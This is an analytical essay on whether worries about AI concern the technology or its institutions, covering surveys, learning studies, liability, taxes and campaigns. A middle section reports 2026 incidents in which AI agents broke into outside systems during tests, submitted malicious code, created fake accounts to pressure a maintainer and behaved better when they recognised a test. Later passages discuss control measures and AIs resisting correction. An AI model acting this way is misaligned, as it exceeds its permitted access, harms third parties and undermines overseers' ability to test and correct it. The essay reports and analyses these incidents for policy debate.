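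The five qualities together predicted 91.4% of the variation in average ratings across uses, while risk and benefit alone predicted 69.6%. People therefore seem to consider more than whether AI is safe and useful. But someone might tick "unnatural" because they already dislike the use. To allow for this, the researchers averaged the views of people who accepted each use with those of people who rejected it. The qualities still predicted 46.6% of the variation.

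For the 40 uses by organisations, the results give this formula, in which each quality is the share of people who ticked it:

rating = 5.92 − 1.64 × risky + 1.05 × beneficial − 2.27 × dishonest − 2.62 × unnatural − 0.99 × less accountable

Imagine that a city uses AI to decide who gets public housing. New rules then require safety checks and make a named official answer for every decision:

| Share who tick each quality | Before the rules | After the rules |
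|---|---|---|
| Risky | 50% | 30% |
| Beneficial | 50% | 50% |
| Dishonest | 10% | 10% |
| Unnatural | 40% | 40% |
| Reduces accountability | 50% | 10% |
| Predicted rating | 3.9 | 4.6 |

The invented rules raise the system's rating from just below the neutral point of 4 to somewhat above it. If nobody thought the system unnatural, the rating would rise by another point, to 5.6, but it is hard to think of a law that would have this effect. The calculation assumes that the qualities cause the ratings, which the survey could not prove.

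Institutions can change some of the five qualities more easily than others. Accountability depends mostly on rules, and it mattered far more for organisations' uses of AI than for personal ones. Dishonesty often comes from what people do with the technology. For example, participants gave an average rating of 1.50 to a company that deliberately trains an AI on false data. Unnaturalness is the hardest to change, and 97% of those asked about a romantic relationship with an AI robot ticked this quality.

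Chiang's remark does not fit the objection to AI-controlled weapons well, because governments own nuclear weapons and nobody runs them for profit. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) measures principled opposition to such systems by asking, for example, whether machines should ever decide matters of life and death without human control. Someone who says never may be stating a moral rule, but may also expect machines to kill more civilians. The paper acknowledges that its questions are not suited to testing opposition that depends on results.

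### Whether relying on AI weakens people

The most common worry in Pew's open question was that AI makes people dependent or less inclined to think. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested this with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4. Others used a version that gave hints designed by teachers instead of answers. A third group had only their books and notes.

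During practice, the ordinary chatbot raised students' scores by 48% and the version with hints raised them by 127%. On an exam then taken without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had used only books, while those who had used the version with hints scored about the same as the books group.

Both versions used the same model, so most of the harm depended on the product's design. A school could largely remove the complaint about lost learning by requiring the version with hints. But students who want to finish their homework can open an ordinary chatbot in another window, and many would do so even if a charity ran it. The hints also produced no gain in the exam, although they greatly improved results in practice. The study covered one subject in one school, so it cannot show what happens to adults who use AI at work for years.

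AI may also change how people argue. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to a chatbot and others to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies. The researchers had instructed it to argue for the opposite of each participant's view. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

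Participants in pilot studies said there is little point in trying to persuade an AI, because it has no real opinions or has fixed ones. A company decides whether its chatbot tries to persuade anyone, and the law could restrict that. Users' habit of not arguing back is harder to regulate, because it comes from what they believe about machines. A chatbot that openly changed its position in response to a good argument might weaken this habit, but it might also make people trust the chatbot more.

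*A moral Turing test* seems to find the opposite. Participants read justifications for moral and other choices, some written by people and some by language models, and guessed the source of each. They agreed less with the ones they thought were written by AI, whoever had really written them. It is unclear which caused which, since people may have guessed that an argument came from a machine because they disliked it. The tasks also differ, because a reader judging a finished text is looking for faults, while someone in a conversation has to make the effort to reply.

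None of these studies measured friendships or marriages. A company could make an AI companion flatter its users less or encourage them to see their friends. These changes would help a lonely man who spends every evening with a chatbot because its maker designed it to hold his attention, but they would not satisfy his sister if she thinks affection from a machine is worthless.

### AI agents that broke into real systems

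Loss of control stopped being only a prediction in 2026, when AI systems from several companies entered outsiders' computers during tests of the systems' hacking skills. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had supposedly isolated them from one another. About 700 of them took part in the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test would score them.

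Anthropic disclosed four incidents involving its own Claude models and described them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). It had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. CNN and The Indian Express reported that models from Meta and Google had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

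The configuration mistake was an ordinary human error that a more careful company could have avoided. Anthropic still judged its models' behaviour misaligned, meaning it departed from what the developer intended. The models discounted evidence that the systems around them were real and carried on recklessly. A human tester who found a real company's customer records would probably have stopped to ask.

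Each failure was necessary for the harm. Without the internet connection, the models could not have reached anyone, and even with it, more cautious models would have done no damage. Blaming the company therefore does not show that the technology was faultless, just as blaming slow construction for high electricity prices does not show that data centres had no effect on them.

A government test comes closer to changing the institutions, because the UK AI Security Institute, which ran it, is a public body with no AI product to sell. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes the test. In July, the institute tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and safeguards against hacking off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

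The institute later replayed the situation and told the model that its target was a real person unconnected with the test, but the rate of attacks did not fall. Public testers had found the same behaviour that troubled the companies. However, a company had trained the model, and commercial competition may have affected how carefully it did so. Newer Claude models attacked less often, which suggests that better training can reduce the danger. They also said more often that they were being tested, so their behaviour in tests may not reliably predict how they would act elsewhere.

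On November 16, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The complaint has to be about a company, because a court cannot fine an AI model, but it rests on the claim that the technology is dangerous enough to need strong safeguards.

OpenAI is easier to blame if it could have foreseen the attack. If nobody could have, the company has a better defence in court, but the public has more reason to fear the technology, because nobody knows which safeguards the next system will need.

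OpenAI has since strengthened its containment. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it says it trains its most advanced models without live internet access and can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These measures address much of the complaint about how the company runs its tests. They offer less protection once customers use the models, because an agent that books travel or repairs software has to connect to other people's systems.

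## Whether a technology can be separated from the institutions around it

The attack on Hugging Face needed both agents that would break into another company's computers and a company that had failed to contain them. People who say that most complaints about AI are about institutions have to separate these two causes. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The same technology has different effects under different institutions.
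2. The effects that people fear are the ones that differ.
3. So what people fear is the institutions.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. The managers of the medical practice could dismiss four doctors only because they had the software. Without the software, the same managers would have kept the doctors, so the same reasoning would prove that the doctors fear the software. When a harm needs both a machine and an institution, changing either one removes it. The argument can show at most that changing the institution would be enough, which would still be useful to know because repealing a law is easier than getting rid of an invention.

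### Low bridges and tomato harvesters

By 1980, social scientists commonly advised that technologies matter less than the social or economic system around them. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner agreed that this advice corrected people who ignored the system, but objected that, taken literally, it "suggests that technical things do not matter at all". He described two ways they do matter. People can design or arrange a thing to settle a dispute in somebody's favour, or a technology can require, or strongly favour, a particular kind of authority.

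Winner's most famous example of a design that settles a dispute is the roughly 200 low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, New York. Some leave as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb, and buses were twelve feet tall. Relying on a biography by Robert Caro, Winner wrote that Robert Moses, the official who built the bridges, wanted to keep poor and Black people, who usually travelled by bus, away from his park at Jones Beach. If so, buses would still not have fitted under the bridges even if a fairer government had later welcomed everyone to the beach.

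*Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (Joerges, 1999) calls the story "counterfactual". Caro based it on two interviews, one with an engineer who had worked for Moses and one with a planner who had once measured a bridge with his arm. The planner's interview took place almost half a century after the event. Buses could also reach the beach by other roads. The sociologist Bruno Latour, in Domus' *Bruno Latour* (2022), accepted that the bridges are low but questioned what it means to say that they "embody" politics. A low bridge stops luxury coaches as well as city buses, so it keeps out the poor only where they have no cars.

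Winner's point doesn't depend on the Moses example or on bad intentions. He also mentions the disability movement of the 1970s, which showed how American buses, buildings and pavements shut disabled people out of public life, mostly through neglect. A law that gives wheelchair users an equal right to enter a library doesn't get them inside until somebody builds a ramp. The law can order the ramp, but then it works by changing the building. This is a problem for the changed-institutions test, which keeps the technology fixed, because many good laws work by making people redesign the technology.

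Sometimes the institution explains nearly all of why a technology was adopted. In the mid-1880s, Cyrus McCormick's Chicago factory spent about $500,000 on moulding machines that unskilled workers could operate. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost, and the factory abandoned them after three years. By then they had broken the skilled moulders' union, as intended. An owner with no union to fight would have had little reason to buy them.

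The mechanical tomato harvester is a harder case, because it did save money. Researchers at the University of California developed it from the late 1940s. It cost more than $50,000 and saved growers $5 to $7 a ton. At $6 a ton, and ignoring interest, a grower would recover the price after harvesting:

$50,000 / $6 = about 8,300 tons

A farm producing 10,000 tons a year would reach that in ten months, but one producing 500 tons would need almost 17 years. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs by the late 1970s.

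Nobody seems to have planned the harm, and the inventors worked for a public university. Different institutions could have prevented some of it. For example, twenty small growers could have shared a harvester if they could agree on whose crop to pick first. But the harvester would have replaced the pickers whether a cooperative or a large farm owned it, and only some form of compensation would have helped them.

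### Butterick's argument about AI and democracy

An atom bomb requires strict central command in any country that has one. Supporters of solar power in the 1970s made a similar claim about nuclear energy. Winner quotes the environmentalist Denis Hayes, who thought safe reliance on nuclear power might be possible "only in a totalitarian state". France has produced most of its electricity from nuclear power since the 1980s and has remained a democracy. A reactor needs strict discipline inside the plant, but that discipline doesn't have to spread to the rest of society.

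Matthew Butterick, a writer, programmer and lawyer who represents plaintiffs in lawsuits against AI companies, argues in *Extinction-level capitalism* that AI is inherently political in Winner's sense. He thinks AI will gradually damage democracy by concentrating capital, even if it works exactly as intended and has no malicious users.

In his account, AI companies mainly sell a replacement for labour, so money that employers used to pay in wages goes to the owners of AI. Ordinary people have political influence partly because the economy and the state need their work. Income and payroll taxes, for example, supplied 84% of US government revenue in 2023. If nobody needs people's work, they lose that influence, even if cheap goods make them materially better off.

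This complaint is about more than pay. If the government taxed AI companies and sent every citizen a generous monthly payment, people would have enough money, but they would depend on whoever set the amount and could not strike to raise it.

Norway's government gets much of its income from oil and gas, which need few workers, and the country is still a democracy. But it was already a democracy when it found the oil. If Norway is a fair comparison, AI that replaced most labour would make it easier to concentrate power but would not make that inevitable, and much would depend on how strong a country's institutions were beforehand. The argument that AI would concentrate power also requires it to replace a large part of all work, and so far American payroll records show no widespread job losses.

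### Chernobyl, Xinjiang and Apertus

If people mainly fear effects that depend on capitalism, those effects should shrink or disappear without it. The Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine had no shareholders or competitors. In April 1986, one of its reactors exploded during a safety test and spread radioactive material over much of Europe. The operators had switched off some of the safety systems. The reactor was unstable at low power, and its control rods, which were supposed to slow the reaction, could briefly speed it up as they went in. Some Soviet specialists had known about this flaw for years, but nobody had properly warned the operators.

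Chernobyl is evidence against blaming capitalism, but institutions can still be blamed, because secrecy was a fault of Soviet institutions. Ownership explains little of the difference between Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, where a reactor belonging to an American company partly melted in 1979. That reactor had a strong containment building, which Chernobyl lacked, and very little radioactive material escaped. Institutions affected how likely an accident was and how well the plant could contain it. The size of the worst possible accident depended on the technology, since a wind farm could not contaminate half a continent however secretive its operators were.

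States also build AI. In Xinjiang, in western China, the police have used a system from a state-owned company to gather data on Uyghurs and other residents and pick out people to investigate. Using an unusual amount of electricity could be enough to attract attention. Someone who fears surveillance would be worse off if that state held their data instead of an advertising company. Their fear is still about institutions, but it calls for independent courts rather than public ownership.

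Apertus, the Swiss model, is a very different kind of public AI. Two public universities and the national supercomputing centre released it in September 2025 and published its weights and the details of its training, so anyone can inspect it. It meets publishers' objection to unlicensed copying and doesn't make anyone a billionaire. But it can still cite a court case that doesn't exist or write a pupil's essay, and an employer can still use it to replace a translator.

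| Harm | Profit-seeking company | Authoritarian state | Accountable public body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid use of writers' work | Common | Likely | Avoidable |
| Surveillance | For profit | For political control | Within legal limits |
| Lost jobs | Yes | Yes | Yes, but easier to compensate |
| Invented facts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI that acts against its owner's intentions | Possible | Possible | Possible |

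The first three harms change with the owner, though not always for the better. It isn't clear that the last two change at all. Apertus can't settle the question for the last one. It is much less capable than the leading commercial models, so its record doesn't show how a public body would handle a dangerous system.

### Loss of control with and without competition

Competition could make loss of control over AI more likely, even if it isn't the only cause. *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026) argues that competition pushes AI into use faster than people can control it. This can happen without anyone being reckless.

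Suppose a company can release a new model now or test it for another six months, which would cut the chance of a serious accident from 10% to 2%. An accident would cost $10 billion, of which the company would pay $1 billion and outsiders would bear the rest. The expected savings from testing are:

For everyone: 8% × $10 billion = $800 million

For the company: 8% × $1 billion = $80 million

If a rival would take $300 million of business while the company delayed the model to test it, the company does better by releasing it now. Without a rival, most customers would wait, and the delay might cost only $50 million, so the company would test. It would also test, with or without a rival, if the law made it pay for all the damage from an accident.

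The 2% would remain in either case, because nobody knows enough about controlling the model to remove it. The remaining risk could also be much larger. If the model behaved well whenever it recognised a test, six months of testing might reduce the risk only from 10% to 9%, and a monopoly that had plenty of time to test would be nearly as dangerous as a company that rushed.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's best-known illustration of this danger is an AI told to make paperclips. It pursues the goal so literally that it uses up the Earth's resources, including those that people need to live. The argument doesn't depend on a profit motive, because gaining resources and avoiding being switched off would help with almost any goal. A health ministry could run into the same problem if it told an AI to shorten hospital waiting lists and the AI found it easier to delete patients from the lists than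 to treat them. Human managers have done this too, but a minister can dismiss them. The serious danger would come from a system capable enough to prevent anyone from correcting it.

The two explanations lead to different predictions about what would happen if competition ended. If carelessness is the main cause, developers would test for longer, and incidents would become much rarer among systems of the same ability. If the main cause is that nobody knows how to give a powerful system the right goals, incidents would continue as systems became more capable, and the extra time would help only if researchers used it to find better methods. Both causes could also contribute, as in the example, where ending competition removes eight percentage points of risk and leaves two.

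No experiment can yet measure how much of the trouble with AI comes from the technology and how much from competition, because every leading model comes from a developer with rivals. Ending commercial competition might help less than expected, since Chernobyl's designers had no market rivals and still left a known flaw in the reactor. The rivalry between the United States and China would also remain.

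### "AI as Normal Technology" and its critics

Whether loss of control is mostly an institutional problem depends on how much danger would remain if organisations were careful. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute paper by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that little danger would remain. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal, but over decades.

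Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable. They distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change the world, and argue that people can limit a system's power however capable it becomes. An organisation can give a system only the access its task requires, monitor what it does, and install automatic cut-offs. The danger then depends mainly on what organisations allow a system to do.

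Narayanan and Kapoor expect most organisations to be careful because carelessness is bad for business. If a robot broke traffic laws or stole because someone had told it to fetch paperclips quickly, its owner would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo pulled ahead, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence. Competition did make firms careless in industries such as steamboats and meatpacking, but Narayanan and Kapoor say this carelessness ends once regulation makes companies bear the costs of poor safety.

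Some writers call catastrophic misalignment "speculative" because research may yet show that the risk is zero. They worry more about people using AI to exploit others, and about "the current path of capitalism". They acknowledge that neither markets nor regulators prevented harm from social media, partly because it is much harder to trace a teenager's unhappiness to an app than a crash to a car.

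*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a direct reply, objects that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about AI. It also doubts that people will remain useful supervisors. For years, a chess player working with a computer could beat a computer alone, but by about 2013 the human added nothing. If the same happened in other work, people would be approving decisions they could no longer improve.

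The reply also rejects the idea that commercial self-interest makes developers careful. Many people at the leading companies believe that a catastrophe can be prevented only if a well-aligned system reaches superintelligence first. Their concern for safety gives them a reason to hurry, and a charity that shared their belief would hurry too, so this kind of race could continue even if nobody made a profit. The reply is less convincing when it suggests that control "may not even be a solvable engineering problem", since it offers little evidence beyond the growing complexity of AI models.

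AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues more specifically that outside controls work only against opponents of limited ability, as a spam filter works against an ordinary swindler. An intelligence agency has excellent computer security but still checks that its employees are not enemy spies, because a determined insider can defeat almost any precaution. The project agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that controls are valuable while AI is close to human ability, but disagrees about how long that will last. It also argues that the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads, so a cautious hospital or bank offers little protection to everyone else.

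Criminals are another exception to the slow pace of adoption. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker can misuse a new capability without waiting for an organisation to reform its procedures. That danger doesn't depend on who owns the model, and publishing the weights can increase it.

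The incidents of 2026 changed part of the argument. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit they were "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions" and paid too little attention to risks during development and testing. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so testing a system before using it for real work did not protect outsiders. Kapoor and Narayanan still think known methods of control would have prevented the attack, and they want companies to be liable for what their agents do.

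Their admission supports the institutional explanation, because it identifies carelessness as a cause of the attack. But it weakens their claim that business sense keeps companies careful. The attack also didn't test the critics' main fear, because these agents were bad at hiding what they had done. It is still unknown whether good controls would contain a much more capable system, and Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that control will keep up only if companies invest enough in it.

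### Companies as runaway machines

Some writers think companies are already runaway machines. In a 2017 essay, Chiang argued that an AI that pursues one goal at any cost behaves like a company pursuing profit, and that technology executives find such an AI easy to imagine because they run companies that behave this way.

Blix and Glimmer argue that treating an oil well as an investment turns the ability to extract oil into an obligation, because shareholders will replace a chief executive who leaves too much profit in the ground. Drilling therefore continues even though nobody in particular wants the climate to warm. They suspect that people who imagine a superintelligent machine with a will of its own are often imagining this pressure, and they read the paperclip story as a disguised account of tools that have to make a profit.

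The similarity between companies and a machine that pursues a badly chosen goal is a poor reason to dismiss the danger, though it may explain why the story feels familiar. People have had centuries to develop laws for companies, and companies still pollute rivers when it is profitable. If powerful systems like companies cause harm by pursuing a badly chosen goal, we should expect trouble from a machine that does the same.

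Companies are also easier to stop than the imagined paperclip machine, which would not need customers or staff and, as software, could copy itself to another computer in minutes. A company cannot wipe out its customers or staff and still make a profit. Its employees can refuse an order, leak a document or go on strike, and a court can freeze its bank account.

Organisations can seem inhuman even when they don't seek profit. The political scientist Henry Farrell, in Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology*, describes markets and bureaucracies, including public ones, as vast systems for processing information that bring great collective benefits but can crush individuals. The Australian government's Robodebt scheme had no shareholders, yet it sent people false debts for years. The runaway machine in the stories is at least as much like Robodebt as it is like an oil company.

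## What the economic framing does to the AI debate

Framing means presenting an issue as one kind of problem, which favours some causes and remedies over others. People who read stories about runaway AI as stories about companies tend to propose taxing the companies or breaking them up, while those who take the stories literally want the machines tested or a halt to building more powerful ones.

*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) draws on an analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts about AI and on interviews with 57 people who work in the field. One of the main disputes it found was over whether to slow AI down or speed it up. Writers who use the economic framing usually ask instead who should control AI and who should get the gains.

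### Which remedy suits which complaint

The table compares six remedies with six complaints. A pause here means temporarily halting the development of more capable models while people keep using existing ones.

| Remedy | Lost income | Concentrated ownership | Local costs | Distrust of government | Loss of control | Moral objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redistributive tax | Mostly settles | No | No | No | No | No |
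| Antitrust | No | Mostly settles | No | No | May worsen | No |
| Full payment for power | No | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Liability | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Pre-release testing | No | May worsen | No | No | Partly | No |
| A pause | Delays | No | Partly | Partly | Delays | No |

A tax could restore a displaced worker's income, but it would do little about loss of control over AI. Suppose a company could either release a model now or test it for another six months. Testing would save it an expected $80 million in accident costs but lose it $300 million of business. A 50% tax on profits would halve both figures, so the company would still skip the extra tests.

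Antitrust enforcement could give customers a choice of suppliers, but each supplier would then have more rivals and more to lose by delaying a release. It would not help the translator either, because her employer could buy the same software from several companies instead of one.

Making a company pay in full for its power can address other customers' higher bills but not noise, and it works for bills only if the electricity market lets the company cover its own costs without raising everyone else's price. Liability, the duty to pay for damage done to others, could compensate neighbours for fumes, but courts rarely award damages for a higher market price. Liability may appeal to people who distrust regulators but trust judges.

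Pre-release testing can catch dangerous behaviour, unless the model detects the test and behaves better during it. The public also has to trust the testers, and small developers find the cost harder to bear than large ones do. A pause requires fewer judgements from officials. It would reduce demand for new data centres and give researchers time to find better ways of controlling AI, but if they found none, the danger would return when the pause ended.

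None of these remedies would satisfy someone who thinks a machine should never comfort the dying. That person wants a ban on one use of AI, which can be much narrower than a pause. A law could keep AI out of hospices while leaving developers free to build whatever they like.

### The policies of Schneier and Sanders

Schneier and Sanders propose remedies that match their diagnosis. They want AI companies to pay the full energy and environmental costs of their products, and governments to tax the profits adequately and redistribute the money. They also want strong enforcement of antitrust law and a legal duty for companies to serve people other than their majority shareholders as well.

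Under such a duty, the managers of the medical practice would have to consider patients and staff before dismissing four doctors. They might still dismiss them, because managers who have a duty to everyone can usually justify a decision by pointing to someone it benefits.

Schneier and Sanders reject pauses in AI research, moratoria on data centres and federal screening of the most advanced models. They think these proposals treat AI as a technological problem and neglect the social problems that govern its development. They also expect limits to fail because Chinese developers already give away advanced models with their government's support. They would rather steer AI towards public benefit than slow it down.

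People who want limits can reply that none of the four reforms would have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face in July 2026. In their essay the following month, Schneier and Sanders credit the big developers with making AI systems "better at staying within their guardrails". That may be true of everyday use, but it describes that summer's tests poorly.

Screening, like a tax, changes the rules around the technology. Schneier and Sanders blame developers for choosing to train models that flatter users. If the government refused to approve a model until its developer fixed a dangerous defect, fixing the defect would become profitable.

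The argument about China also counts against the reforms its proponents want. If foreign competition makes it futile for American companies to slow down, it also gives those companies a reason to resist higher taxes and energy costs. Supporters of a pause can say they want an agreement that includes China, although inspectors would need a way to detect secret training.

A pause could also allow time for the reforms that Schneier and Sanders want. American farmers waited 37 years for effective regulation of railway prices, and AI may become dangerous much sooner than that. But patients would wait longer for better medical systems, and researchers might learn little about controlling powerful models if they had none to study.

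The energy proposal might slow AI down anyway. Schneier and Sanders point out that the technology doesn't require companies to keep training new models at the largest possible scale. If companies had to pay the full cost of that training, some would probably do less of it.

### Lost income and copyright in 33 parliaments

Politicians who see AI as an economic threat do not necessarily propose to compensate the losers. For *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They searched these using terms in many languages and found 19,411 that might be relevant. They then used a language model to identify 5,317 that linked AI or automation to work, and to record whether the speaker described a threat or an opportunity and what response the speaker wanted. They did not give the model the speaker's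 party. In a check of 538 speeches, the model and a human coder agreed on relevance 97.8% of the time.

Lost jobs and income made up 53.1% of the threats that speakers described. Control over workers came next at 19.5%, followed by falling behind in the AI economy (14.8%) and gaps in skills (12.5%). The responses looked quite different:

| Response | Share of all responses |
|---|---|
| Investment and support for adopting AI | 55.2% |
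| Regulation and restriction | 21.8% |
| Training | 20.6% |
| Compensation, such as unemployment insurance or a basic income | 2.3% |

Speakers seldom asked for compensation, partly because many saw no threat. Parties of the right, including the radical right, mostly presented AI as an opportunity and wanted investment. Radical-left speakers described a threat in about nine out of ten of their speeches that took a clear view, but even they mostly wanted regulation and seldom asked for compensation.

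Copyright and the protection of creative work and the media made up 36.1% of the regulation and restriction category. Safeguards against job losses made up 27.2%, and rules on human oversight and software that manages workers only 13.0%. As a share of all responses, copyright comes to:

36.1% × 21.8% = about 8%

That is more than three times the share for compensation. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that AI may not yet have produced a large enough group of losers to organise politics around compensation. This fits the employment data from the United States and France, where the most likely losers are young people who were not hired. Writers and musicians, by contrast, can name the works that companies copied, and they already have professional associations and laws they can use.

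The 2.3% slightly understates support for economic remedies, because the researchers counted taxes on automation as regulation. The copyright figure is less certain than those for the main categories, because it comes from an exploratory method of grouping speeches by topic. The study covers only speeches about work, so it cannot show how much parliaments worry about loss of control.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

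Some critics of the industry say that talk of human extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and false information, and that this distraction suits AI companies.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the charge in three online experiments during 2024. The first involved 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about extinction, AI's present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

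Reading about extinction raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If it also distracted them, their ratings of present harms should have fallen. These are the changes in those ratings:

| Rating of present harms | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
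| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the 0.18 rise is statistically significant after adjusting for the many hypotheses tested. The 0.42 fall in the second experiment narrowly missed that standard. It is the only sign of distraction, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. People in the third experiment considered present harms more likely than catastrophic ones, regardless of what they had read.

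But a participant can rate every danger highly, while a parliamentary committee has limited time. If it holds ten hearings a year and spends four on extinction, it has six left for everything else. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, similarly treats the experiments as evidence against the idea that individuals are distracted, but leaves open how political agendas, funding and regulators' attention are affected.

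*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, considers how talk of extinction might distract from present harms. One proposed step is that such talk attracts hype and investment. The paper offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the rapid development that followed made more people worry. It accepts that technology executives could distract from present harms when they resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves.

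The reverse is also possible, since talk of jobs and electricity bills could make people less worried about loss of control. Hoes and Gilardi had one group read only about present harms. They chart that group's ratings of catastrophic risks in the third experiment beside those of the other groups, but they do not discuss whether reading about present harms lowered them. Nobody else seems to have published a test of this, but Hoes and Gilardi's data are public, so another researcher could run one. The blog post *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* predicts that one worry will strengthen another, but the experiments support that only weakly.

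### Using everyday complaints to slow AI

Some campaigners for AI safety already use everyday worries to win support. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while extinction had the least in every demographic group. The paper gives three psychological reasons: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers they have never experienced. It recommends campaigning on everyday harms to create demand for regulation, which could also reduce the larger risks.

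The Hugging Face attack weakened the third reason. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups the research firm held in July and August 2026. In the first round, the firm supported its case with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, but these did not persuade conservatives. In the second round, it described the attack instead. Most participants had not heard of it, many were horrified, and catastrophe no longer seemed implausible.

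The firm's recommended message starts with jobs, data centres and harm to children, then covers the attack and then future catastrophes. It ends with proposals, including federal testing and more power for citizens over data centres. Focus groups are small, and nobody knows how well the story of the attack would have worked without the opening about everyday problems. Participants had also supported the proposals in the first round whether or not they feared a catastrophe.

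Data centres are an obvious shared concern for the two causes, because developers need them to train larger models. Chueri and Törnberg mention a 2025 report in which Senator Bernie Sanders warned of the loss of nearly 100 million American jobs. A few months later, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a federal moratorium on new AI data centres. People who object to noise in their neighbourhood could support the bill, as could people who fear superintelligence.

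Their alliance might not last. If a company built a silent data centre with its own power plant, that would resolve the first person's complaint without making the second any safer. A moratorium is also an imprecise way to control AI. Developers could train a more dangerous model in an existing data centre, on computers they now use to answer customers' questions, or build abroad.

Campaigners who win support by talking about jobs also risk getting a policy that deals only with jobs. A government could respond with training courses, which parties of all kinds supported in the parliamentary study, and then consider the problem solved.

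### The statement on Anthropic

In November 2026, critics combined the economic and safety complaints against Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement* and published it the day before the company first sold shares to the public. It begins, "Anthropic warns that recursively self-improving AI could concentrate power and escape human control". Recursively self-improving AI means systems that help build more capable versions of themselves.

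The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build such AI first, using its reputation for safety to court investors, weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week. The share sale raised over $81 billion.

The signatories include the economist Oliver Hart, the environmentalist Bill McKibben, the head of the Authors Guild and several leaders of groups that want to pause AI. Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, also signed, though *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) identifies him with a movement that wants to accelerate technology. People with such different aims could agree partly because the statement proposes no remedy.

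The complaints in the statement would need different remedies. If Anthropic stopped calling itself a safety company, it could no longer be accused of hypocrisy, but its models would be just as dangerous. If it stopped developing AI, its rivals could still build self-improving AI. Anthropic's behaviour is useful to campaigners who want a pause, because it suggests that competition can push even a company that believes AI is dangerous to keep developing it.

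The charge about lobbying followed a dispute over a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than a bill already under discussion and could make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. He thought Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of safety. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company said it would revise the draft. The draft alone cannot prove a motive, since a company might also propose a modest bill because it expects a stronger one to fail.

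### Liability and the bills in Congress

Economists recommend making polluters pay for the harm they do to others, and some members of Congress want to apply the same idea to AI that escapes its developer's control. On November 19, two Democrats and a Republican released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety plans and incident reports. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes a sentence in which Jacobs blames both the companies, for writing their own rules, and their models, for escaping from tests and hacking other companies.

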